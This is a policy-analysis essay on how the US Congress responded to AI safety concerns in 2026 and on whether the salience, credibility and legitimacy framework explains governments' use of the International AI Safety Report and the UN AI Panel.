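In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were soon negotiating a bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks said the resignation was a large part of the motive.

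The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, had described much of the plan by 11 September, including a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release. Nobody designs a plan this detailed within days of a resignation, so the senators or their advisers must have had most of these ideas already.

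Others brought out ideas they had prepared earlier. A year before, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would make developers submit their systems to a federal testing programme. Now they pressed for a vote, writing that hacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Solender (2026) observes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings gave new life to existing proposals. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, in a post whose web address includes the words "policy window".

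Campaigners relied on the same events. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and independent evaluations, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Both follow AI risk closely and must have known about the Report, so they presumably thought the incidents would persuade senators more than the Report would.

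The policy window soon closed. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and many policy ideas, but political conditions were unfavourable.

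### November: the AI safety caucus

The politics began to change with the elections, after which Democrats were due to take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). On 19 November, Whitesides, Moran and the Democrat Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote legislation and arrange briefings after AI incidents. Seven of its 26 other founding members are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047, also joined.

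In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the founders wrote that the July break-in at Hugging Face and three similar incidents at Anthropic had "underscored the need" for Congress to understand these risks. Beyer also cited warnings from leaders and researchers at AI companies. The release links to Wired and the Associated Press for details of the incidents, although the UN Panel had published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months before the release.

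On the same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a bill to require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier AI companies. Beyer mentions a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Those experts could include the Report's writers, but "warnings" would be an odd word for a review of evidence, and Beyer had just used a similar phrase about people at the companies.

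| Date in 2026 | Text | Reasons the authors gave | An assessment among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Release on the Kill Switch Act | Two incidents and a poll | No |
| August | Release on monitoring self-improving AI | The July break-in and a statement by AI company employees | No |
| 16 September | Coalition's letter to the Senate | Incidents and whistleblowers | No |
| 19 November | Release on the caucus | Incidents and warnings from company insiders | No |
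| 19 November | Release on the outline bill | Incidents and warnings from experts | No |

Whitesides, Moran and Beyer each had a part in two of the releases, so these are not five independent observations. But the pattern matches the one in Westminster, where a Commons committee also relied on witnesses and incidents that autumn.

### Did the assessments prepare the ground?

An assessment could have prepared Congress for these events even if no one mentioned it. If it did, its risk categories, definitions or preferred remedies should appear in the bills, ideally in a form that nobody else had used. SB 53 passes this test because one of its findings repeats a list from the Report in the same order.

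The risk categories in Congress are much less distinctive. The caucus's founders warned of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security". The first two resemble the Report's malicious use and malfunctions, but governments had already paired them at Bletchley. In the AGORA copy of their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal define an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. All of these would fit into the Report's three categories, but so would almost any list of AI risks.

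Definitions are a better test of influence, and Lieu and Moran clearly didn't copy the interim Report's definition of loss of control. In the Report's wording, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Loss of control*, society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents. Under the Kill Switch Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a model outside testing pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A kill switch would come too late to help under the Report's definition, whereas the bill treats a loss of control as the time to use one.

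Lieu and Moran may have taken the term "loss of control" from Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill had used "loss-of-control scenario" ten months earlier. The term was also familiar in Washington think tanks. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) used it to discuss emergency planning in a July RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is closer to the Report's, because it requires that the human operator can no longer prevent or reverse the outcome. The Report's meaning may therefore have spread further among specialists than among legislators. Lieu and Moran take their definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 US act.

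The remedies also have older American sources. In December 2024, a month before the Report's first full edition, a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans published more than 80 recommendations on AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). Beyer was a member. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. California law already requires the safety frameworks and incident reports in the November outline.

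The Report could have reached Congress indirectly through SB 53, but the parts of the law that Congress seems to have borrowed don't come from the Report. Lieu and Moran's revenue threshold and reporting deadline match the law's rules, while the phrase that does come from the Report doesn't appear in the federal releases. Another Californian phrase may have reached Congress, since Beyer's line that "we can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe" is nearly identical to a sentence in Newsom's 2024 veto message.

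### What pushed the other way in 2025

The Report's first full edition came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. It fared badly that year in Washington and at the summits, whose hosts had turned to AI's opportunities. In May 2025, a budget bill in the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), and the Senate removed the ban from the bill in July. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (2025), Rep. Don Beyer called the order an attempt to kill responsible safety reforms.

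Kraus blames the wider retreat from AI safety that year mainly on the new administration, but also on industry lobbying and competition with China. Comparing 2025 with 2026 helps a little to separate these causes. Competition with China was still a concern in September 2026, when Thune promised guardrails that would not harm America's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". That competition may have weakened the proposals, but it didn't stop leading Republicans from negotiating one.

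Industry pressure has been less consistent. Andreessen Horowitz committed $25 million in 2025 to reshaping AI politics, according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*, and a rival group formed to support guardrails. By September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory rules. The Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, called for national safety standards after the elections. Companies may want federal rules partly because these could override stricter state rules, as part of the Senate proposal would have done.

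Of the three forces, only the administration stayed in place and kept the same position through both years. On the day details of the Senate proposal appeared, Trump said that existing powers were enough, and Rozen reported that any bill was unlikely to become law. This makes White House opposition the best explanation for why Congress talked so much about AI safety and enacted so little. But a comparison of two years can't rule out many other explanations, and the three forces overlap, because lobbyists and worries about China both influence the White House.

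### How much is left for the assessments to explain?

The assessments explain almost none of the timing of Congress's proposals on frontier AI. The Report's second full edition came out in February 2026, but the burst of proposals began in July. If the new edition had triggered them, Congress would likely have acted in the spring. The UN Panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July, less than two weeks before the date stamped on the Kill Switch Act, but the idea behind the bill was already two years old.

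The assessments explain little of the content of AI policy either. Without them, Congress would very probably have debated similar bills in the same months, and the White House would have opposed them for the same reasons.

The Report may still have helped make loss of control a respectable concern before there was an incident to cite. The best place to look for this influence is the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It came eight months after the Report's first full edition and ten months before the Hugging Face disclosure, so it can't have been a reaction to that event. The bill defines "scheming behavior", a term the Report had discussed, but AI companies and researchers were using the term too, and the bill doesn't cite a source. The aides who drafted the definitions would know where they found them.

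## What makes policymakers use one scientific assessment and ignore another?

Members of Congress did not name a scientific assessment when they explained their AI bills in 2026, though California's working group had relied heavily on one a year earlier. Researchers had already seen a similar difference in environmental policy, where some assessments of climate change, acid rain and biodiversity changed what governments did, while others by equally distinguished scientists had almost no visible effect.

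The best-known explanation comes from a group of researchers around William Clark and David Cash at Harvard. They argue that people use an assessment if they find it relevant to their decisions (salience), believe it (credibility), and think its producers treated them fairly (legitimacy).

In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the opening chapter of a book of case studies, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) recall that their group first expected influence to depend on a report's content and how closely its writers were linked to its users. They were especially interested in credibility. Halfway through the project, they decided that getting the science right was not enough, and that in almost every case they had been wrong to concentrate on the report. The process around it seemed to matter more, including who took part, what they argued about, and whether scientists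 and officials kept talking after publication.

### Three judgements by the people who use an assessment

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), gives the fullest definitions. Salience is how relevant information is to someone's decision. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will begin, so an accurate forecast of the season's total rainfall may be of little use. Information can also lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, or describes a whole continent when the user manages one river.

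An assessment is credible to its users if they think its information meets scientific and technical standards. Few ministers can check a climate model themselves, so they judge an assessment's credibility by who took part, which organisation was in charge, and whether that organisation has been right before.

An assessment has legitimacy with a user who thinks the process was unbiased and took account of the values, interests and circumstances of the people concerned. A government might accept every number in a report and still reject it because nobody from its region helped choose the questions.

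Whether an assessment has these qualities depends on who is judging it. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state geological survey's study of an aquifer. State officials find it credible because the survey employs the state's best geologists and other scientists have reviewed the work. Local landowners distrust the same study because they think the geologists don't understand conditions on their land.

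The same reasoning could explain why one report influences some governments and not others. In its early years, the IPCC put a lot of effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants. But participants from developing countries began to question how few of their scientists and perspectives it included. In another chapter of the 2006 book, Frank Biermann asks why international reviews of climate and biodiversity science had far less effect in India than in richer countries.

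Cash and colleagues think an assessment must meet a threshold on all three judgements, and that one that falls short on any of them will probably fail, however well it does on the other two. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Some of the world's leading biodiversity scientists helped write it, but its intended users, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

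Clark and colleagues call passing all three thresholds "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence, since a government may already be firmly committed to a policy or may not care about the issue.

### Why improving one can damage another

A step that improves one of the three judgements often harms another, so the organisers of an assessment cannot simply work on each in turn. The table gives examples from Cash and colleagues.

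| Step | What it can improve | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Let officials help choose the questions | Salience | Credibility, if the science looks political |
| Keep the scientists away from politics | Credibility | Salience, because users no longer shape the questions |
| Limit the role of sceptics and unconventional experts | Credibility | Legitimacy |
| Include many more groups | Legitimacy | Salience, if they change the subject to something the user can't act on |

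These conflicts aren't inevitable. Adding scientists from poorer countries to an assessment that richer countries dominate could make it fairer, supply missing knowledge and raise questions that more governments care about. Cash and colleagues admit they have no formula for getting the balance right.

For *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (2013), Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues asked scientists and officials how such conflicts arise in practice, using two workshops of 11 people each and eight interviews, mostly about biodiversity assessments. The paper describes four trade-offs.

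One obstacle to an influential assessment is that taking part can be hard for individuals. Scientists build careers on journal articles, so time spent on an assessment can set them back, and officials may have trouble getting permission to travel to meetings about science. An interviewee said that contributors to the UK's National Ecosystem Assessment, a two-year project that depended on volunteers, were exhausted after 13 months. An assessment becomes less credible if the best scientists drop out and less salient to policymakers if officials stay away.

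Another trade-off is between a clear message and a full account of the uncertainty. A scientist who worked on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, a UN report, said that the summary left out the uncertainties in projected extinction rates, even though the scientists considered those uncertainties one of their main findings. The simpler message made the problem more concrete for delegates. Antarctic researchers argued hard for new rules on managing the sea, but had little success until policymakers saw "a nice picture from the sea bottom".

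Officials don't always want simple answers. One policymaker called it "completely wrong" to think they can't cope with ambiguity, and said that scientists who present their results as absolute truth leave officials with a choice between obeying and ignoring them. Sarkki and colleagues suggest that officials may welcome uncertainty while they are still defining a problem, and want firmer advice once they have to carry out a policy.

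Speed can also conflict with quality. One official said that governments could not wait three years for peer-reviewed papers. But the IPCC's 2007 report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC's opponents exploited it. Better review might have caught the problem.

The last trade-off is between answering governments' questions and raising new ones. Governments had not asked for the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, and one interviewee thought this made it easy to ignore. But scientists who answer only governments' current questions may miss the next problem.

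### Communication, translation and mediation

Later writers usually cite the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) for the framework. In it, Cash and colleagues argue that organisations can improve all three judgements at once if they manage the boundary between science and policy well. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on public warnings of eruptions.

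They describe three kinds of work at this boundary. Communication means that scientists and users talk throughout a project, not just when the report comes out. Translation means putting each side's jargon into words the other understands, and often turning an official's question into one a scientist can answer. Mediation means helping people with different interests settle disputes, such as whose data to use.

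One of the book's cases, on water in the American Great Plains, shows how this can work. Farmers there pump water from the High Plains aquifer for wheat, corn, cotton and livestock, and by 2002 signs that they were taking too much had been increasing for about 25 years. In southwest Nebraska, a local water management district built computer models of the aquifer with the county extension agent, whose job is to connect farmers with university research.

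Farmers and state managers gave the modellers questions to answer, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. The US Geological Survey did the complex modelling and had other scientists review it. University researchers added economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measured the water in local wells. The district's manager and the extension agent coordinated the groups and explained each group's work to the others.

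Cash and colleagues think the arrangement led people to judge the models salient, credible and legitimate. The models were salient because their users had chosen the questions. Peer review made them credible to scientists, and local measurements helped make them credible to farmers. They seemed legitimate partly because the two intermediaries each answered to more than one side. The manager answered to voters and state agencies, and the agent answered to a county committee and the university.

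Several districts in Texas had no such intermediaries. By the late 1990s, their managers knew they needed to regulate pumping but lacked close ties to university researchers, the Geological Survey and state officials. They did not have the evidence to persuade local people that regulation was worthwhile, or to choose between different rules. At the end of the decade they began to build the relationships that Nebraska already had.

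The comparison supports the theory but doesn't prove it. Texas law has traditionally given landowners strong rights to the water under their land, which would make regulation harder there with or without a good model. Nebraska's farmers may also have been more willing to cooperate in the first place, in which case the intermediaries would be partly a result of that willingness.

Intermediaries also need different arrangements in different places. *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development*, a study of international agricultural research by Clark, Tomich and colleagues, found that their success depends in large part on who takes part, to whom the organisers are accountable, and the use of "boundary objects", such as maps or models that people on both sides can work with even if they understand them differently. The Nebraska models fit this description.

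### A test with 15 cases

Most of the evidence for the framework comes from case studies like this one. The best quantitative test is probably *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (2016), by Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts. Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and flood protection.

Posner and his co-authors compared 15 regional cases from around the world in which researchers had tried to inform environmental planning. They used surveys of decision-makers and expert reviews, according to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*. They checked whether salience, credibility or legitimacy predicted several measures of impact on decisions. Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than salience or credibility. Features of the process that made the research seem more legitimate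 also helped explain its impact.

All 15 cases came from the Natural Capital Project, a research partnership, and used its software, InVEST. This makes them easier to compare, because differences in impact are less likely to come from differences in scientific method. But it may also explain why credibility predicted so little. Because the software was the same and well regarded, credibility may have varied too little between cases to account for why some succeeded and others failed. Legitimacy could vary more, because it depends more on how each local team behaved.

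Fifteen cases are also too few for a reliable ranking. With a sample this small, a correlation has to be above about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that legitimacy had a correlation of 0.6 with impact and credibility had one of 0.4. Only legitimacy would be significant, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.85 for legitimacy and from −0.14 to 0.76 for credibility. These intervals overlap so much that credibility could easily be the more important of the two.

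Cause and effect could also run the other way, since officials who have already used a piece of research have a reason to remember the process as fair. McKenzie worked with the Natural Capital Project, so the study was not fully independent of the work it evaluated.

Even a much larger study of this kind wouldn't test the boldest claim, that an assessment needs all three, because finding that legitimacy is correlated with impact doesn't show that it is necessary.

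### Are the concepts clear enough?

Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object to using these three concepts as evaluation criteria because the concepts are "hazy" and have several meanings. The definitions in the 2002 working paper by Cash and colleagues support this objection because they overlap. The paper says that people doubt the credibility of information if they think that interests, rather than science, determined the results, but it also defines legitimacy partly as a lack of bias. So if a government rejects a report because oil companies paid for it, one researcher could record a lack of credibility and another a lack of legitimacy.

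In the 15-case study, legitimacy predicted impact better than credibility did, but that finding is informative only if people can tell the two apart.

The concepts can help people design assessments even if the boundaries between them are unclear. Someone planning an assessment who asks whether farmers will trust it, and whether they will think it fair, may notice that no farmers are involved. It doesn't much matter which concept that problem falls under. Governments seem to have found the concepts useful in this way, since they adopted them in 2010 when they were planning IPBES, the biodiversity body. But someone trying to explain why governments used an assessment still has to measure the three concepts separately.

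A second group of critics thinks the framework is too static. *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues, 2015) proposes adding "iterativity" because scientists and policymakers usually interact continuously and change their judgements as they do.

Interviews that Sarkki's team published in 2013 describe two contrasting cases. Scientists studying the economics of biodiversity gave governments clear figures early on, in time for the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. This earned them enough standing to be more open about uncertainty later. In fisheries, scientists offered a range of options, but policymakers often chose the most optimistic one or exceeded it, and many fish stocks collapsed or nearly did. This damaged the scientists' credibility, although policymakers had not followed most of their advice.

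The original researchers would probably accept most of this. Cash and colleagues had noted that credibility changes as users see whether predictions come true, and one of the book's lessons for practitioners is to "develop influence over time". Because iteration is a feature of the process and not a judgement by users, it explains how the three judgements change rather than adding a fourth. But including iteration makes the framework harder to test, because a survey taken after a decision may record judgements that the decision has changed.

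### What policymakers say they want

Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, argue that these three concepts mostly reflect how scientists see the problem. They interviewed more than seventy policymakers working on urban water and concluded that applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility described the policymakers' needs better.

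Cash and colleagues include both applicability and timing in their definition of salience, so some of this is a difference in vocabulary. Accessibility is more of an addition, because an official can consider a report relevant, sound and fair and still not manage to read it.

None of the four criteria is directly about fairness, though, and legitimacy was the best predictor in the 15-case study. Both results could be right. Water officials who mostly deal with familiar experts may take fairness for granted until someone breaks the rules, so they wouldn't list it among their needs. Officials may also prefer to say they rejected a study because it was late, rather than because they distrusted the people who wrote it. Or the difference may come from the settings, since neither urban water policy nor 15 projects using the same software is typical of science advice. Finding out which explanation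 is right would take a study that asked officials what they valued and also tracked what they used.

### Power and interests

Governments may use the assessments that suit them, ignore the rest, and then describe the ones they like as relevant, credible and fair. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars of international relations would expect this. These scholars think that powerful countries use assessments to manipulate weaker ones, and that governments assume other countries produce information to gain an advantage.

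Some of the book's own chapters also point to politics. Stacy VanDeveer studied why assessments of acid rain became more influential in Central and Eastern Europe, and mostly credits changes in the wider political situation rather than in the assessments. According to Clark and colleagues, Wendy Torrance reaches a similar conclusion about climate assessments, including one from a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, that transformed the debate after earlier ones had failed to.

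The framework can accommodate these cases. A government that wants closer ties with Western Europe has a new reason to care about acid rain, so the same assessment becomes more salient to it. But if politics determines salience, politics explains the change in policy, and the people designing an assessment have much less control over its influence than the framework suggests. They may only be able to make sure that a good assessment is ready when governments become interested.

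Another criticism is that assessments leave people out. Miller and Erickson argue in *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies* that global assessments help shape the political order, and that attempts to present science in one unified framework too often exclude people from global decisions. Legitimacy in Cash and colleagues' sense only partly protects against this, because it depends on what an audience believes. If every participating government considers a process fair, for example, the assessment might be influential even though it unfairly ignores fishing communities that none of those governments represents.

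### Is the explanation circular?

The most serious problem is that researchers often judge an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy after learning whether policymakers used it. If a ministry adopts an assessment's advice, for example, its officials may tell a researcher that the assessment was relevant, sound and fair, and the researcher may conclude that this is why they used it. If another ministry ignores an assessment, the researcher looks for whichever of the three qualities was missing. These concepts are so broad that the researcher can nearly always find one lacking.

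*Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a programme that provides satellite data through regional centres. It states that placing the centres in respected institutions "conferred legitimacy", that working with leading scientists "ensured credibility", and that involving users in the design "guaranteed salience". These effects are plausible, but in that passage they are inferred from how the organisers designed the programme, not from any measure of what users thought.

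The thresholds make the theory even harder to test. Cash and colleagues say that these vary between issues and over time, and that their point is "not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist". If policymakers use an assessment that many people consider unfair, a defender of the theory can always say that the threshold for legitimacy must have been low in that case, so no result could count against the theory.

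Clark and colleagues wrote that they wanted to explore propositions, not test hypotheses, and they chose their cases partly to give later scholars something to test. Some later writers have stated the claim more confidently without much new evidence. For example, Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy, cite Cash and colleagues and write that perceptions of the three "determine whether it is used".

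### What would make the framework testable?

Researchers could avoid most of the circularity by surveying the intended users before those users make a decision. The researchers would name the audience in advance, ask separate questions about relevance, soundness and fairness, and publish the thresholds they expect. Later, other people who hadn't seen the survey answers would use drafts and records to judge whether the assessment had changed the decision.

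A good test would also distinguish the threshold claim from the weaker claim that all three help. Suppose officials rate two assessments out of 10.

| | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Assessment B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two assessments are each rated in three respects. A has the higher average but scores below 4 in at least one respect, while B scores at least 4 in all three. If strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, officials should be more likely to use A. If an assessment needs at least 4 in every respect, they should ignore A and might use B. In that second case, the lowest of the three ratings should be a better predictor of use than the average across many assessments. The Natural Capital Project's 15 cases could in principle be analysed this way, but they would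 be too few to give a clear answer.

The researchers would also have to record how well each assessment's findings suited the government's existing plans. If the three ratings no longer predicted anything once they accounted for this, the critics who emphasise power would be right. The researchers would also have to exclude cases where a law obliges officials to use the evidence, or where a minister quotes it to support a decision already made, because neither requires anyone to think the assessment is fair.

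If governments clearly changed policy because of assessments they had rated below a threshold for salience, credibility or legitimacy, that would count heavily against the claim that all three are necessary. A highly rated assessment that governments ignored would not refute the claim, because the three could be necessary without being sufficient. But if governments ignored many highly rated assessments, the three qualities would explain little of why they use some assessments and not others. Researchers could start testing the claim with an assessment that nobody has read yet, such as the UN Panel's report due in May 2027.

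## Do salience, credibility and legitimacy explain the record of AI assessments?

Nobody surveyed governments about the Report or the UN Panel before publication, so there is no direct record of how relevant, sound or fair they expected either one to be. But governments could see in advance who was writing each assessment, who paid for it and what it covered. Several also told the UN General Assembly what they wanted from the Panel months before it published anything. If the framework is right, this information should predict which governments later used which assessment.

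### What governments could see in advance

| | Report, 2026 edition | UN Panel, preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sixteen days before the New Delhi declaration | Five days before the Geneva Dialogue |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Writers | Over 100 contributors; the chair has the final say | 40 members, in "broad consensus" |
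| Who chose them | The chair chose the writers; governments nominated advisers | The Secretary-General proposed them; the General Assembly appointed them |
| Review | Government nominees and outside experts | Wider expert consultation still to come |
| Support | UK government and Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain, the Omidyar Network Fund and UN staff |
| Industry ties | Industry experts among the interim version's advisers | Four members employed by US technology companies |

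The Report has the stronger claim to credibility, mainly because more people had more time to check it. According to the United Nations text, the Panel's members wrote their own report in the three months after they first met, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Tucker and colleagues write in Tech Policy Press that the Panel warns about companies testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies for its claims about what AI can do. They also wanted the Panel to show where its members disagreed.

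The Panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological weapons and whether existing AI rules work. Admitting this probably helps its credibility but hurts its salience, because a ministry drafting an AI law wants to know which rules work.

The Panel looks stronger on legitimacy. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, and eight are from Africa. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that few countries, most of them rich, were behind the interim Report, and that the UK had set the procedures by itself. The interim Report also covered only risks, and Ireland's nominee to its advisory panel published a short dissent calling its tone "excessively negative".

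The table below gives rough scores for these features for four audiences. The scores are judgements based on the design of each assessment and on what governments had said they wanted. They do not take into account how anyone later used the texts.

| Audience | Report: salience | Report: credibility | Report: legitimacy | Panel: salience | Panel: credibility | Panel: legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
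| EU | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| US federal government since 2025 | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| China | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Developing countries as a bloc | Low | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

The Report was more useful to the EU than a broad survey because the EU was writing rules for the same models the Report covers. The Panel was more useful than the Report to developing countries because it covers unequal access to AI, which the Report mostly doesn't. The credibility scores are the least certain, since few governments have commented publicly on the quality of the science.

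### Governments wanted different kinds of legitimacy

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, but governments' speeches that day show they wanted different things from it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU said it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building and full inclusion. It warned other delegations not to mistake the bloc's flexibility in the negotiations for a compromise on those priorities.

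They repeated these positions when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the EU and its partners called independence "essential to its legitimacy". The UK asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreement. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

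Some of these wishes conflict, as Tony Oweke explained in June 2026 in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke had represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating its experts, but richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The richer countries mostly won. UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*.

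Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should have no undue influence. Oweke doubts that the Panel can guarantee this when four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The doubt is reasonable, but a panel with no one from those companies would know less about the most advanced models, because private companies build most of them.

Governments also wanted to confine the UN to administrative support. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET, the UN's digital office, and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. In practice ODET coordinates the secretariat, and staff from several other agencies served as rapporteurs. Three people helped with drafting. They work for the United Nations University but answer to the Panel on content.

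Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution, which doesn't specify how the Panel should make its own rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides matters such as conflicts of interest and how to approve a report. The UN Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to settle these matters themselves while also producing a report every year, whereas a full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years.

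Oweke negotiated for one side, and European diplomats may remember this differently, but the EU's own statements fit the account. This account means the Panel is not simply more legitimate than the Report. The Panel's independence is what the EU asked for and less than the developing countries wanted. The Report even gives some governments more access, because their nominees comment on its drafts, while no government seems to have been able to comment on the Panel's.

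Tucker and colleagues would like the Panel to earn trust by publishing its members' interests and the size and conditions of each donation. The European Medicines Agency already puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Publishing this information would cost little and would probably help. But the IPCC keeps its authors' individual declarations confidential and has still had plenty of influence, so publication can't be necessary for governments to use an assessment.

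### Why did the United States reject both?

The US did not break the consensus when the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. It was clearly willing to object that day, because it forced a vote on a different resolution and was the only country to vote against it. Six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The vote was 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the US in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

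The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the United Nations record, the US also said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

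In the framework's terms, this is an objection to legitimacy, but an unusual one, because the reported US reasons did not include biased members, unfair selection or poor science. The US did object to the Panel "as currently constituted", which could refer to its membership, but two of the members are American. If a government thinks the UN should not assess AI at all, the Panel can't win it over by choosing its experts more carefully.

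The vote also fits a wider pattern. In July 2026 only the US and Israel opposed a declaration on urban development that 148 countries supported, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). The US objected to several parts of the wording, including those on sanctions, climate change and gender. A government that votes against the UN this often is probably not judging each UN body on its merits. Israel, by contrast, had joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel.

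The Report does not come from a UN body, so the US could not object to it on the same grounds. But the US declined to back the 2026 edition after backing the previous one, as Bengio confirmed, and does not appear to have given a public reason. The chair, the secretariat and the basic method had stayed the same. The scope had narrowed, dropping bias and the environment, which should have made the Report more acceptable to an administration that objects to UN texts on gender and climate. But the government in Washington had changed since the US nominated its adviser to the earlier edition under President Biden. Political alignment, meaning how well an assessment suits what a government already wants, explains the US decision much better than anything about the Report.

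### The case for two reports

Two years earlier, a group of experts had predicted some of the trouble. Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and the University of Oxford in July 2024, when the UN was still negotiating over whether to have a panel. They argued that no single assessment could do everything governments wanted:

- Including every country builds support but makes the work slower.
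- Covering every topic interests more governments but leaves less room for depth, and gives them more to disagree about.
- Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the findings more rigorous but leaves out the newest data, much of which belongs to companies.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrow annual one on the risks of advanced AI, continuing the existing Report in a permanent home outside the UN. The two teams could share advisers and staff, but Pouget and colleagues warned against tying them too closely, because delays and political pressure could then spread from one to the other.

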